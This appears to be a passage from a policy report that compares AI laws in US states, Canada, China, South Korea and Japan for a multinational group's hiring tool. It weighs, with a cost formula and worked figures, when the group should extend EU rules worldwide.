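| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in the state | No AI meant to discriminate unlawfully | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general, after 60 days to correct |
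| California, privacy regulations | Businesses with roughly $28 million in revenue, data on 100,000 people or households, or most of their revenue from selling or sharing data | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or human appeal | 1 January 2027 | California Privacy Protection Agency and attorney general |

The Connecticut entries rest largely on Mills (2026), *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Mills lists impact assessments among the duties in Colorado's new law, but the signed text does not require them, so a group should check the Connecticut act itself.

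A tool that unintentionally rejects more older applicants could break the Illinois law but not the Texas one, because Texas requires intent, which unequal results alone do not prove. Colorado and California also differ on human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's privacy regulations apply only when a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool falls outside those regulations if a reviewer understands its output, weighs it with other information and can change the decision. Colorado's law probably covers the same tool even with that reviewer. California's separate employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, also cover tools that only assist a human decision.

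Even so, one state's law may influence practice elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reports the law firm Mintz's prediction that software vendors nationwide may adopt Colorado's documentation because their customers in Colorado will need it. This would be a small US version of the de facto Brussels effect.

### What the president can do without Congress

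In the December order, Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list objectionable state laws. He also threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states with such laws. He instructed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when state laws that make companies alter truthful AI output conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which it enforces.

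Trump's executive order directs federal officials but does not repeal state laws. Under the Constitution's supremacy clause, federal statutes override conflicting state law, and so can rules that agencies make with powers Congress gave them. The order is neither a statute nor such a rule, so an employer that ignored Colorado's law could not use it as a defence. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. The same test applies to the FTC argument, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

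In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported a Trump administration proposal that named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had repealed two months earlier. The proposal does not change state law, and no company has to follow the ban.

Congress could displace state AI laws by statute, but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In 2026 the White House published a policy framework urging Congress to preempt state laws. In June, ABC News reported that leading members of both parties had sharply criticized a bipartisan House draft. Mills wrote in October that there was still no federal AI law, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan was preparing companies for the Colorado and California rules due to start in January.

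The administration has also backed challenges to laws that look like consumer protection, although the White House had said it would leave such laws alone. Minnesota banned AI tools that make realistic nude images from photographs of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, and the Justice Department supported it (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*), and xAI has appealed. A group that sells an image generator has little to gain from waiting for the outcome, because the EU's ban on nudify tools took effect on 2 December and no federal rule requires a company to offer them.

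### How far one state's law can reach

The Constitution's commerce clause gives Congress power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have inferred from it that a state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, even where Congress has passed no law. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they can also strike down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

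A state law can still have large effects elsewhere. California prohibits selling pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm is. Pork producers, nearly all of them outside California, argued that the state was regulating farms in Iowa and North Carolina. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to adopt a general rule against state laws with effects in other states, although the justices disagreed about how to weigh the burdens.

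Colorado's AI law looks fairly safe from a commerce clause challenge because it treats local and outside firms alike and protects Colorado residents and people seeking opportunities in Colorado. The challenge would be much stronger if Colorado tried to regulate how a Texas employer hires Texans for jobs in Texas. Following many different state laws is costly, but after National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), that cost is a better argument to put to Congress than to a court.

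### Bias controls that one government wants and another attacks

In its complaint, the Justice Department predicted how a company would comply with Colorado's 2024 law. The company would monitor its tool's results, find differences between groups, and adjust the tool to remove them until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The department argued that this made the law itself discriminatory. Baker McKenzie quotes the department's claim that Colorado was forcing companies to build "discriminatory ideology" into AI systems.

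The EU will expect much of this from Toronto. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and take measures to prevent and correct it. So one of the group's controls could satisfy a German regulator while resembling the conduct that the US government condemned in court.

That does not make the control illegal in the United States. The Justice Department's complaint was against Colorado, and the equal protection clause binds governments, not private employers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers private employers. It prohibits treating applicants differently because of race or sex, as well as practices that produce unequal results without a good business reason. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to enforce the second prohibition as little as possible, but it remains in the statute and applicants can still sue under it.

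Suppose Toronto's tool, in a trial, shortlists 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women with similar qualifications, and engineers find that it lowers scores for gaps in employment. They could add points to every woman's score, but Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores by sex, and a ranking tool would probably count as a test. Alternatively, they could check whether gaps predict poor performance and, if not, remove that factor for everyone. The same rules would then apply to every applicant, and the tool would probably become more accurate.

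Fixing a tool before it ranks real applicants is legally safer than throwing out its ranking afterwards. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after seeing them broken down by race. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for discrimination.

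The group's common baseline can require bias tests before launch and corrections that apply to everyone, and ban adjustments by race or sex in every country. If a European regulator required more, the group could make a separate version for Munich. Some risk remains either way, because a lawyer in Denver could use the test records that reassure a regulator in Munich to show that the company knew about a disparity and left it in place.

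### Colorado's law and the Denver subsidiary

The Denver company is a deployer because it does business in Colorado and uses the tool to choose whom to interview. The tool ranks applicants, so it almost certainly counts as materially influencing the decision.

Toronto is the provider in Europe but may not count as a developer in Colorado. Colorado's definition excludes a company that develops a tool for internal use, including by affiliates, as long as it does not make the tool available to "another person" for such decisions. Denver is legally another person, so a strict reading could remove the exemption for the affiliate use it seems to cover. The mention of affiliates suggests that legislators meant to exempt groups like this one.

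If Toronto is exempt, Colorado law does not require it to send Denver any documentation. Denver still has to explain the tool's role to rejected applicants and tell them the tool's version number if they ask. It therefore needs the group AI policy to require Toronto to provide what the law would require from an outside vendor. Any agreement under which Toronto covers Denver's losses from Denver's own discrimination would probably be void, because the rule against such agreements applies to any contract for using these tools in decisions of this kind.

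Suppose 200 people apply for a job as a service engineer and Denver's recruiters interview the ten whom the tool ranks highest. A notice beside the job advertisement covers the first duty. The other 190 must receive an explanation within 30 days, and any of them can ask for a human review. The reviewer must read the application itself and not just accept the ranking. Fifty reviews would take several days' work, and Denver may argue that some of it is not commercially reasonable. Recruiters could reduce requests by reading more applications before they reject anyone.

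The duties depend on where the applicant lives and where the job is. An applicant from Utah for the Denver job is covered. When Denver's recruiters rank candidates for Munich, applicants who live in Colorado are covered and those who live in Germany are not. Sending every rejected applicant the same explanation is easier than tracking this case by case, particularly since the group will have to notify Munich applicants from December 2027 anyway.

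Denver could also wait for the court to rule on xAI's request, but sending notices costs little and the pause restrains only the attorney general. A rejected applicant can sue Denver under Colorado's discrimination law whatever happens to SB 26-189.

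## Canada's stalled AI law and the rules of China, South Korea and Japan

Canada has no general AI statute. The federal government proposed one in 2022, but the bill lapsed in January 2025, and the government has since turned to narrower bills on privacy and online safety. Until those pass, a group based in Toronto works under privacy, employment and banking rules that differ by province and industry.

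### What AIDA would have required

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was one of three parts of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. The other two would have replaced the federal privacy law and created a tribunal to hear appeals in privacy cases. AIDA covered companies that designed, developed, supplied or managed AI systems in international or interprovincial trade. The federal bill relied on such trade because the provinces regulate most employment and contracts.

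A company would first have had to decide whether its system was "high-impact". If it was, the company would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether its measures worked, publish a plain-language description of the system, and tell the minister if the system caused or was likely to cause material harm. Most breaches would have carried fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. The worst offences, such as recklessly releasing a system that then caused serious harm, would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5%, and possible imprisonment.

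The bill left Cabinet to define "high-impact" later by regulation. In a March 2023 paper, the government said it expected no rules to apply before 2025.

### Why so many people objected

Businesses could not tell from the text whether AIDA would bind them. Executives from large technology companies told the House of Commons industry committee that the bill was too vague. The government argued that regulations are easier to update than statutes, which is true but does little to help a company decide what to build. In November 2023 the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, and added duties for general-purpose AI. By then the committee had started hearing witnesses on the old text.

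Civil society groups and academics objected that the minister in charge of promoting the AI industry would also have enforced the law, through a commissioner inside the same department. They also objected that AIDA covered harm to individuals but not to communities, that it exempted federal government institutions, and that the government had drafted it with almost no public consultation. Companies mostly wanted a narrower law and rights groups a broader one, so amendments that pleased one side were likely to annoy the other.

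None of this came to a vote, because the committee spent months on the privacy part of the bill, stuck on the proposed tribunal, and never reached AIDA's clauses. Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, and C-27 died that day (Gowling WLG, 2026). AIDA fell along with the privacy law in the same bill, so its failure was not Parliament's verdict on regulating AI.

### The 2026 strategy and Bill C-36

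In June 2026 the Canadian government published a national strategy, *AI for All*, and introduced two bills within a week. The strategy does not bind companies. *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026) presents the privacy bill as a step in carrying out the strategy.

Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June, is the third attempt in six years to replace the federal private-sector privacy law, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026). It revives the privacy half of C-27 and leaves out the AI half. Gowling WLG found nothing in it like AIDA, and no tribunal either. What remains for AI is a set of duties on automated decisions:

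- Companies must be open about their use of automated systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions about people. C-27 contained a similar disclosure duty, as DLA Piper (2026) notes.
- If a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the person may ask for an explanation.

Because the bill covers recommendations, a company could not escape it simply by having an employee make the final choice.

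A five-member Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would enforce the act, with power to issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue. Gowling WLG adds that certain offences would carry penalties of up to C$25 million or 5%, the same limits as in AIDA. Using a commission partly addresses the old objection that the same minister would both promote and police the industry. Today the federal privacy commissioner can investigate companies but cannot order them to change.

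For a multinational, the transfer rules may matter as much as the AI rules. Before sending personal information out of Canada, a company would have to complete a privacy impact assessment and put safeguards in place, and the commission could ask to see the assessment. A Toronto parent company that stores Canadian customers' records in Denver would need to complete this assessment.

Canada's privacy bill, C-36, is moving slowly. Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) showed no second-reading debate by late July. In late August, Parliament still listed the bill at second reading, when members debate a bill's principle before sending it to committee. In late October, Geist (2026) counted privacy reform among the digital bills still under debate in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*. The commission that would enforce C-36 did not exist at the start of December. Parliament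 Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that, even if the bill passes, the act is not expected to take effect until about 2030. A group should treat C-36 as a guide to where the law is heading and comply with the rules already in force.

### Bill C-34 and chatbots

Bill C-34 is further along. The government introduced it on 10 June, and most of the argument about it concerns a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The bill would also give AI chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content and have protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important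 first step whose effect depends on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, wants Ottawa to also address chatbots' tendency to flatter their users, according to Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026).

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the House heritage committee on 1 December that the bill leaves 50 key decisions for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the commission (Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). Critics also complained that AIDA left key details for later. According to Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, an opposition member in the October debate cited the government's estimate that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to be appointed and issue rules or guidance. A company that runs a public chatbot can prepare its crisis protocols now, since any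 version of the bill is likely to require them, but it cannot yet design to a Canadian standard.

### What binds a group in Canada now

| Rule | Who it binds | What it requires | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal privacy law (PIPEDA) | Businesses that handle customers' data; employers only in federally regulated industries such as banking, airlines and telecoms | Meaningful consent, purposes a reasonable person would accept, access and correction | 2001, in stages |
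| Quebec's private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | Businesses in Quebec | Notice of decisions made entirely by automated processing; reasons and a chance to put one's case to a person, on request | 22 September 2023 |
| Ontario's Employment Standards Act | Employers with 25 or more employees | A statement in public job advertisements if AI screens, assesses or selects applicants | 1 January 2026 |
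| Guideline E-23 of the federal banking supervisor, OSFI | Federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies | An inventory of models, risk ratings, and controls over each model's life, including AI models | 1 May 2027 |

British Columbia and Alberta have their own privacy laws, which, like Quebec's, protect employees. Ontario has no such law for private employers. An Ontario pump maker's job applicants therefore fall outside both federal and provincial privacy law, and Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) describes C-36 as similar in scope to the current federal law. Gittens and colleagues advise companies that use AI in hiring to be ready to explain it, but C-36 would not require this of most Ontario employers.

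Quebec's rule applies only to decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing. If a recruiter in Montreal reads the applications and uses the ranking as one input, the rule does not apply. If the recruiter opens only the top ten and the software in effect rejects the other 190, those 190 have a good argument that no person made the decision about them. Penalties for the most serious offences under the act reach C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Quebec also requires a privacy assessment before personal information leaves the province.

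Ontario requires much less. An employer must disclose in a job advertisement that it uses AI, but need not explain how the tool works, test it for bias or offer a review. The rule does not cover advertisements for jobs performed outside the province, so a Toronto recruiter who advertises a Denver vacancy consults Colorado law instead.

The banking guideline is not a statute, but the supervisor can secure compliance in other ways, such as requiring a bank to hold more capital. The guideline also covers foreign banks' Canadian branches, so a New York bank with a Toronto branch will need its global model inventory to include the models the branch relies on.

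Human rights law fills some of the gap. Ontario's Human Rights Code prohibits employment practices that disadvantage a protected group without good reason, whether or not the employer intended it. An applicant rejected by a biased tool can therefore bring a claim without any AI law, but would first have to find out that the tool is biased.

### The voluntary code of 2023

While AIDA was before Parliament, the government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023. Signatories promise to assess risks, test for bias, publish information about their systems, mark generated content and monitor for misuse. BlackBerry, the Toronto model developer Cohere, OpenText and Telus were among the first to sign, and IBM joined later that year. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta were not among the first signatories. Tobi Lütke, head of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, publicly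 refused to support the code, arguing that Canada needed more builders and not more referees.

The code has no penalties and no regulator. The government meant it as a stopgap until AIDA took effect, but AIDA stalled. A group can borrow its text for a generative AI policy, but the code offers little guidance on a tool that ranks job applicants.

### Whether a group without a statute imports a foreign one

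Canada has no AI law, and some Canadian groups follow the EU's rules, but it is hard to tell how many do so by choice. Cohere signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models as well as Canada's code, but it sells in Europe, where the AI Act applies to it anyway. Company disclosures are weak evidence of voluntary adoption for the same reason, since many of the non-EU companies that cite the AI Act presumably do business in Europe.

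A Canadian company giving applicants in Ontario a right it legally owes only to applicants in Munich would be better evidence. Companies rarely publish that kind of detail, and there is little published evidence on Canadian firms.

There is clearer evidence that Canadian lawmakers borrow foreign text. Ontario's definition of AI for job advertisements follows the OECD's almost word for word, and the EU's definition also draws on the OECD's. C-36's test of a "legal or similarly significant effect" closely tracks the GDPR's article on automated decisions. Companies can therefore more easily reuse a procedure built for Munich, because Canadian law will recognise its categories. A company that follows Canadian rules can also end up close to European practice.

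### What the Toronto parent should do for its own applicants

The law requires the Toronto parent to include one sentence about its use of AI in job advertisements for Ontario applicants. The group has to build controls and explanations for Munich and Denver anyway, so extending them to Toronto would mostly take recruiters' time.

It makes sense to adopt the bias tests, logs, explanation and human review in Ontario, because they help applicants or improve the tool. Ontario has no counterpart to the EU's conformity assessment and registration, with no database for registering the tool and no authority to receive the file.

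The Ontario code restricts employers from asking applicants questions that classify them by race, sex or another protected ground. Employers may still collect such data to monitor discrimination, but they should separate it from the application and keep it from the recruiters who choose whom to interview. The Toronto annex therefore needs its own procedure for collecting this data, even though the whole group uses the same bias test.

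Promising too much is also a legal risk. If the company advertises a human review of every rejection in Toronto and then does not provide it, applicants can hold the written statement against it. It would be wiser to introduce the review in Denver first, count how many people ask for one, and then offer it in Toronto.

### China: filing, labelling and content control

China has several binding regulations instead of a single AI act. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not undermine state power or national unity.

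A 2024 technical standard set numerical thresholds for these requirements. Providers were to keep at least 2,000 test questions and check a sample of the model's answers, at least 90% of which had to be acceptable. They also needed questions that the model should refuse and questions that it should not, with at least 500 of each. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit discourages providers from trying to pass with a model that refuses everything.

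Since 1 September 2025 China has also required AI-generated content to carry a label that users can see and another in the file's metadata. The EU requires machine-readable marking too, so a group can include one marking system for both in its common policy and put China's exact format and wording in an annex.

Someone in China has to submit the filing, keep it current and answer the regulator's questions, although the group can take the contents from its central register.

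A multinational group cannot include China's content controls in its common baseline, because a model trained to avoid subjects the Chinese government forbids would also censor answers for users in Munich and Denver and be a worse product there. A group that wants to serve the Chinese public therefore needs a separate version, often built on a Chinese company's model, or must stay out of that market.

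The Toronto company's hiring tool is an easier case. The generative AI measures exempt systems that are not offered to the public in China, so they would not cover internal use in a Shanghai subsidiary. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 still applies. It lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and refuse such a decision if software alone made it. The company must also assess the impact in advance and keep the record for at least three years. The explanation and review procedures for Denver would cover most of this, but sending Chinese applicants' data to Toronto raises a separate question under China's data export rules.

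### South Korea: a representative in the country

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it and label its output. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes hiring and loan screening, must manage risks, be able to explain results, provide for human oversight and keep documents. A group that prepares for the EU's high-risk rules will already have most of these controls and can meet the Korean duties by adding an annex on notices and terminology.

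The requirement to appoint a domestic agent is different. A foreign AI company with no address or place of business in Korea must name one if it passes any of several thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly €600 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won
- an average of at least a million users a day in Korea

A company that has had a serious safety incident may also have to appoint an agent. The agent deals with the government on the company's behalf, and the law treats the agent's violations as the company's own.

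Suppose the Toronto group, with sales of €2 billion, begins selling its hiring tool to Korean manufacturers without opening an office in Korea. Its pump sales put it over the revenue threshold for appointing a local agent, even if it has only three Korean customers for the software. The group AI policy cannot meet this duty by itself, because the agent must be a person or company in Korea with authority to act. The policy can make the agent's job possible by requiring Toronto to send documents promptly.

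It is less clear whether the act's duties apply to a Korean subsidiary that only uses the tool to hire its own staff. The act places most duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services with it, and treats those who only receive such a service as users. The duties more naturally fall on Toronto, which supplies the tool.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or less than €20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine gives a large company little reason to comply, and a Korean customer that asks for proof of compliance before signing a contract probably gives it a stronger one.

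### Japan: a duty to cooperate

Japan's AI law, which took full effect in September 2025, mainly promotes AI research and use. Businesses are expected to use AI responsibly and cooperate with government measures, but the law sets no fines for those that do not. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Detailed expectations are in the voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries published in 2024. Japanese privacy, copyright and consumer laws remain binding.

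A group can absorb nearly all of this into its common policy, because the policy probably already contains what the guidelines recommend, such as risk assessment, transparency and human oversight. A Japanese annex can be short, but it should name a person in Tokyo who can answer a ministry's questions and has access to the records in Toronto, since a company that cannot explain what its system did will find it hard to cooperate.

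## When one standard is cheaper than several

A group sometimes finds it cheaper to do more in Denver or Toronto than local law requires. The best-known theory of when this happens is Anu Bradford's. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), she argued that the EU can spread its rules abroad without treaties or other governments' cooperation, through a de facto effect in which companies that sell in Europe also follow EU rules elsewhere.

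### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions, all of which must hold:

- The market is large. What matters is how much of a company's trade depends on it. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but it did change what Korean and Japanese manufacturers made.
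- The government has the capacity to write detailed rules and enforce them, if necessary by shutting companies out.
- Its rules are stricter than those of other countries.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay in Europe when the EU regulates toys, whereas traders can take their business to another financial centre if the EU taxes it.
- Companies cannot sensibly split their products or conduct by market. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

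Market size, capacity, strictness and immobile targets give the EU power over what foreign companies do in Europe. Only non-divisibility leads those companies to do the same elsewhere. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) says that non-divisibility "does the most analytical work in the theory".

A product can be hard to split between markets for legal, technical or economic reasons. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which American authorities had cleared. The companies could not merge in only some countries, so the European decision ended the deal everywhere. Google had technical trouble separating European data from the rest, so it changed its practices worldwide. Dow Chemical could have made different chemicals for different markets, but a single process was cheaper, so it announced that all its production would meet EU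 rules.

Other products and practices are easy to vary by region. Film distributors gave DVDs regional codes so that they could set different prices and release dates in each region. Labour standards are also easy to vary, because a company that pays German wages in Munich saves nothing by paying them in Denver.

The software in the Toronto group's hiring tool resembles Dow's chemicals, since the group can build it once and use it everywhere. Checking the tool's rankings resembles the wage bill, because every extra application takes more of the recruiters' time.

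### The 2022 forecast for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung used Bradford's theory to forecast the effects of the AI Act outside Europe, based on the European Commission's 2021 draft. They estimated that the EU accounted for 5% to 20% of world spending on AI, and cited estimates that compliance would add at most 17% to the cost of developing a high-risk system. They therefore thought most multinationals had good reason to stay in the EU market.

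Whether a company sells its EU version elsewhere depends largely on variable costs, which grow with each use or customer, and on how early in development a separate version has to diverge. Tesla met a European rule on driver assistance by limiting Autopilot through a software update, a cheap, late change that left its cars in other countries unchanged. A rule about training data can force a company to split its product much earlier, known as "early forking", and train a second model. That is expensive, so the company has more reason to use the compliant model everywhere.

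| Part of the 2021 draft | Would companies apply it outside the EU? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and live facial recognition by police | Unlikely | The bans mainly bind governments, and a company can simply withdraw a banned product |
| Ban on manipulative techniques | Possible | If it covered recommendation algorithms, companies might redesign them once for all markets |
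| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Weakly | A notice is cheap to show everywhere and just as cheap to show only in Europe |
| High-risk systems: documentation, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Fairly likely | Mostly one-off costs |
| High-risk systems: quality of training data | Likely, unless the rules require European data | A second version would need its own data and training |
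| High-risk systems: human oversight | Less likely | Cost grows with use, and a company can add it late |

The forecast also varies by industry. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest effect for medical devices, because manufacturers usually sell one device worldwide and would have to repeat costly clinical studies for a second version. They expected little effect on credit scoring, which national companies mostly do under national rules. They were unsure about hiring tools. Bad publicity about biased software pushes companies towards the strictest standard, but employers in different places look for different things in candidates, so developers may train separate models.

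The forecast could not fully account for lawmakers later adding more bans and duties for general-purpose models. No one can yet test its predictions about high-risk systems, because those rules do not yet apply. If Anthropic's worldwide marking of Claude's output is more than legal caution, transparency duties may be spreading further than the forecast implied. Privacy law provides an older test of the same reasoning.

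### The choice as a formula

Siegmann and Anderljung also express the choice between one version and two as a comparison of profits. A company that stays in Europe pays to build the EU version either way, so that cost doesn't affect the choice. The choice depends on whether the company would make more profit outside the EU with the strict version or with a separate one.

Call the yearly value of an unrestricted product outside the EU V. With the strict version, the company earns V − L + R − v·q. With a separate version it earns V − M. It should therefore extend the strict version if

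v·q + L − R < M

where

- v is the extra cost of each use under the strict rules
- q is the number of uses a year outside the strict market
- L is the yearly value lost because the strict version does less or works more slowly
- R is the yearly gain from customers' greater trust
- M is the yearly cost of keeping a second version.

The formula assumes that the strict version is legal everywhere, as Siegmann and Anderljung also do.

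Suppose the group applies its Munich safeguards in Denver and Toronto, with the following invented figures. A recruiter who costs €48 an hour spends five minutes checking the tool's ranking of each application, so v is €4. L, the yearly cost of slower hiring and lost features, is €100,000. R is zero, because applicants to a pump maker do not choose it for its software. A second version costs €400,000 a year.

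| Applications a year outside the EU | Strict version everywhere | Separate version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | €180,000 | €400,000 |
| 75,000 | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| 200,000 | €900,000 | €400,000 |

The break-even point is 75,000 applications a year. Below that, the group saves money by applying the EU rules it follows in Munich to all applicants. A mainly European company with a few foreign offices is therefore more likely to extend EU rules than a large American company that does a tenth of its business in Europe.

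M is the hardest figure to estimate. It includes training and testing a second model, keeping a second set of documents, and working out which rules cover each applicant. The group would also have to keep Denver's rankings out of the database that Munich's recruiters search. Some American farmers faced a similar problem with genetically modified crops. Growing varieties the EU had not approved would have required separate fields, equipment and storage for the European market, so they grew only approved ones.

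Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study for the Commission, which estimated that a quality management system, the set of procedures a provider uses to check its own compliance, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. With the setup cost spread over five years, the total is €110,000 to €137,000 a year. A second system for countries with lighter rules could be simpler, so this part of M would probably cost no more than that.

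The result depends heavily on v. If recruiters check only the rankings that applicants contest, and one applicant in ten contests, v falls to 40 cents and the break-even rises to 750,000. Trust matters less in this example, but a company that sells hiring software to other employers might value it more. Bradford notes that some companies want a single global brand, or cannot risk suggesting that they treat Europeans better than other customers. If R were €100,000, the break-even would be 100,000 applications.

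Treating the safeguards as one package can also mislead. The group could run the Munich software everywhere but have recruiters check every ranking only in Munich. Suppose the separate instructions and audits cost €20,000 a year and the €100,000 loss comes entirely from the software. At 20,000 applications, this arrangement costs €120,000, against €180,000 for the full strict version. Extending human review as well would be worthwhile only below 5,000 applications a year. A group that compares costs for each safeguard will probably extend logs and documentation and keep the labour-intensive duties in Europe, much as the 2022 forecast suggests.

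Local law changes the sum as well. In Denver, v should include only the cost of reviews beyond those that Colorado will require anyway.

### When the law may change

The calculation so far assumes that the law stays the same. Suppose the group receives 100,000 applications a year outside the EU, and a separate version would cost €400,000, which is €100,000 less than the strict version. If the other places where the group recruits adopted EU-style rules next year, it would have to replace the separate version quickly, at a cost of, say, €600,000.

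If p is the chance that the government later adopts the strict rule, the separate version has an expected cost of €400,000 + p × €600,000. The strict version, at €500,000, is cheaper once p is above one in six. So if a late conversion would be expensive enough, it can make sense for a company to follow a rule that its government will probably never adopt.

Laws can also be scaled back, as Colorado's was. A group that had extended full human review to Denver in anticipation of the 2024 law would have paid for checks that were never required. So p should be the chance that a law takes effect and stays in force, which is lower than the chance that a legislature passes one.

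A group can reduce this risk by building the review screens and logs into every version and switching them on where needed. If that cut the cost of a late conversion to €200,000, the strict version would be cheaper only if p exceeded one half. But the same switches also make it easier to run different versions, which reduces M. Bradford similarly notes that technical barriers give companies a reason to invent ways of dividing their products. Non-divisibility may fade as software becomes easier to configure.

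### Global integration and local adaptation

Researchers in international business study much the same choice as a tension between global integration and local adaptation. A group integrates an activity by running it once for all its companies, to share the cost and keep results consistent. It adapts an activity by letting each subsidiary fit it to local customers, workers and laws. Both pressures can be strong at once, and groups often respond to them differently for different activities. A car maker may design one engine for the world and leave advertising to national offices.

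The formula treats local variation only as a cost, but adaptation can also improve the product. A ranking tool trained on American CVs may undervalue a German apprenticeship, and a model trained for Germany would probably choose better engineers. A group that already maintains separate models for that reason has paid most of M before any regulator requires them.

If keeping the EU safeguards out of the Denver model costs only €50,000 a year, the group would not extend them at any volume, because the slower hiring and lost features would already cost €100,000. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly conclude that companies already selling different products in different markets are likely to continue doing so. The group might still want one approval process and one register for all its models.

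### Critics who expect limited influence

Alex Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings, 2022) distinguishes international platforms from localised software. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a network of users that crosses national borders, so a change made for Europe tends to affect everyone. A developer that builds a separate hiring model for each employer or region would probably follow the Act only for the models used in the EU. It might keep logs everywhere, since logging costs little once it is built, but it would be less likely to pay for human oversight and quality management.

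This argument fits the formula and is closer to Siegmann and Anderljung's than the two titles suggest. They disagree mainly about chatbots. The Brookings analysis expects websites everywhere to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, because the notice is trivial to add. Siegmann and Anderljung reply that it is also trivial to show the notice only to European visitors. Since v and M are both close to zero here, the answer depends on whether customers like being told, rather than on the cost of compliance.

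The Toronto tool falls between Engler's two types because one group shares it across several countries. Engler's example of an in-between case is staff management software. Its vendor might comply everywhere so that multinational customers can use it freely, or might charge more for use in the EU.

Bradford's argument requires EU rules to be the strictest, but *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) argues that the Act may not be stricter than the laws other countries adopt, in which case complying with it would not be enough elsewhere. Colorado's 30-day deadline for explaining rejections supports this criticism. Bradford had anticipated part of the problem. If one country is stricter on one point and another on a second, a company will write a local annex if it can split its product, but otherwise it may end up following a combination stricter than either law.

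Almada also expects resistance. Companies may lobby against EU-style laws that they find burdensome or can avoid by selling different versions, and governments that want control over their own technology may prefer local rules. Many countries also lack the experts to run a system like the EU's. These obstacles mostly affect the de jure Brussels effect, because a company that finds it cheaper to sell one version can do so without its own government's agreement or a capable regulator at home.

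The broadest challenge comes from *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025), which argues that AI lacks the features that made earlier EU digital rules spread. Social networks are hard to divide, and a few companies dominate the market. AI applications are more like plug-ins that customers can swap and suppliers can tailor, so Crum expects a fragmented market in which separate versions are easy to sell. Crum also finds the Act largely procedural, with many standards left for later. Crum proposes "experimentalist governance" instead of a single rule-setter. In this theory, governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another's results and copy what works. Crum treats this and the Brussels effect as points on a spectrum.

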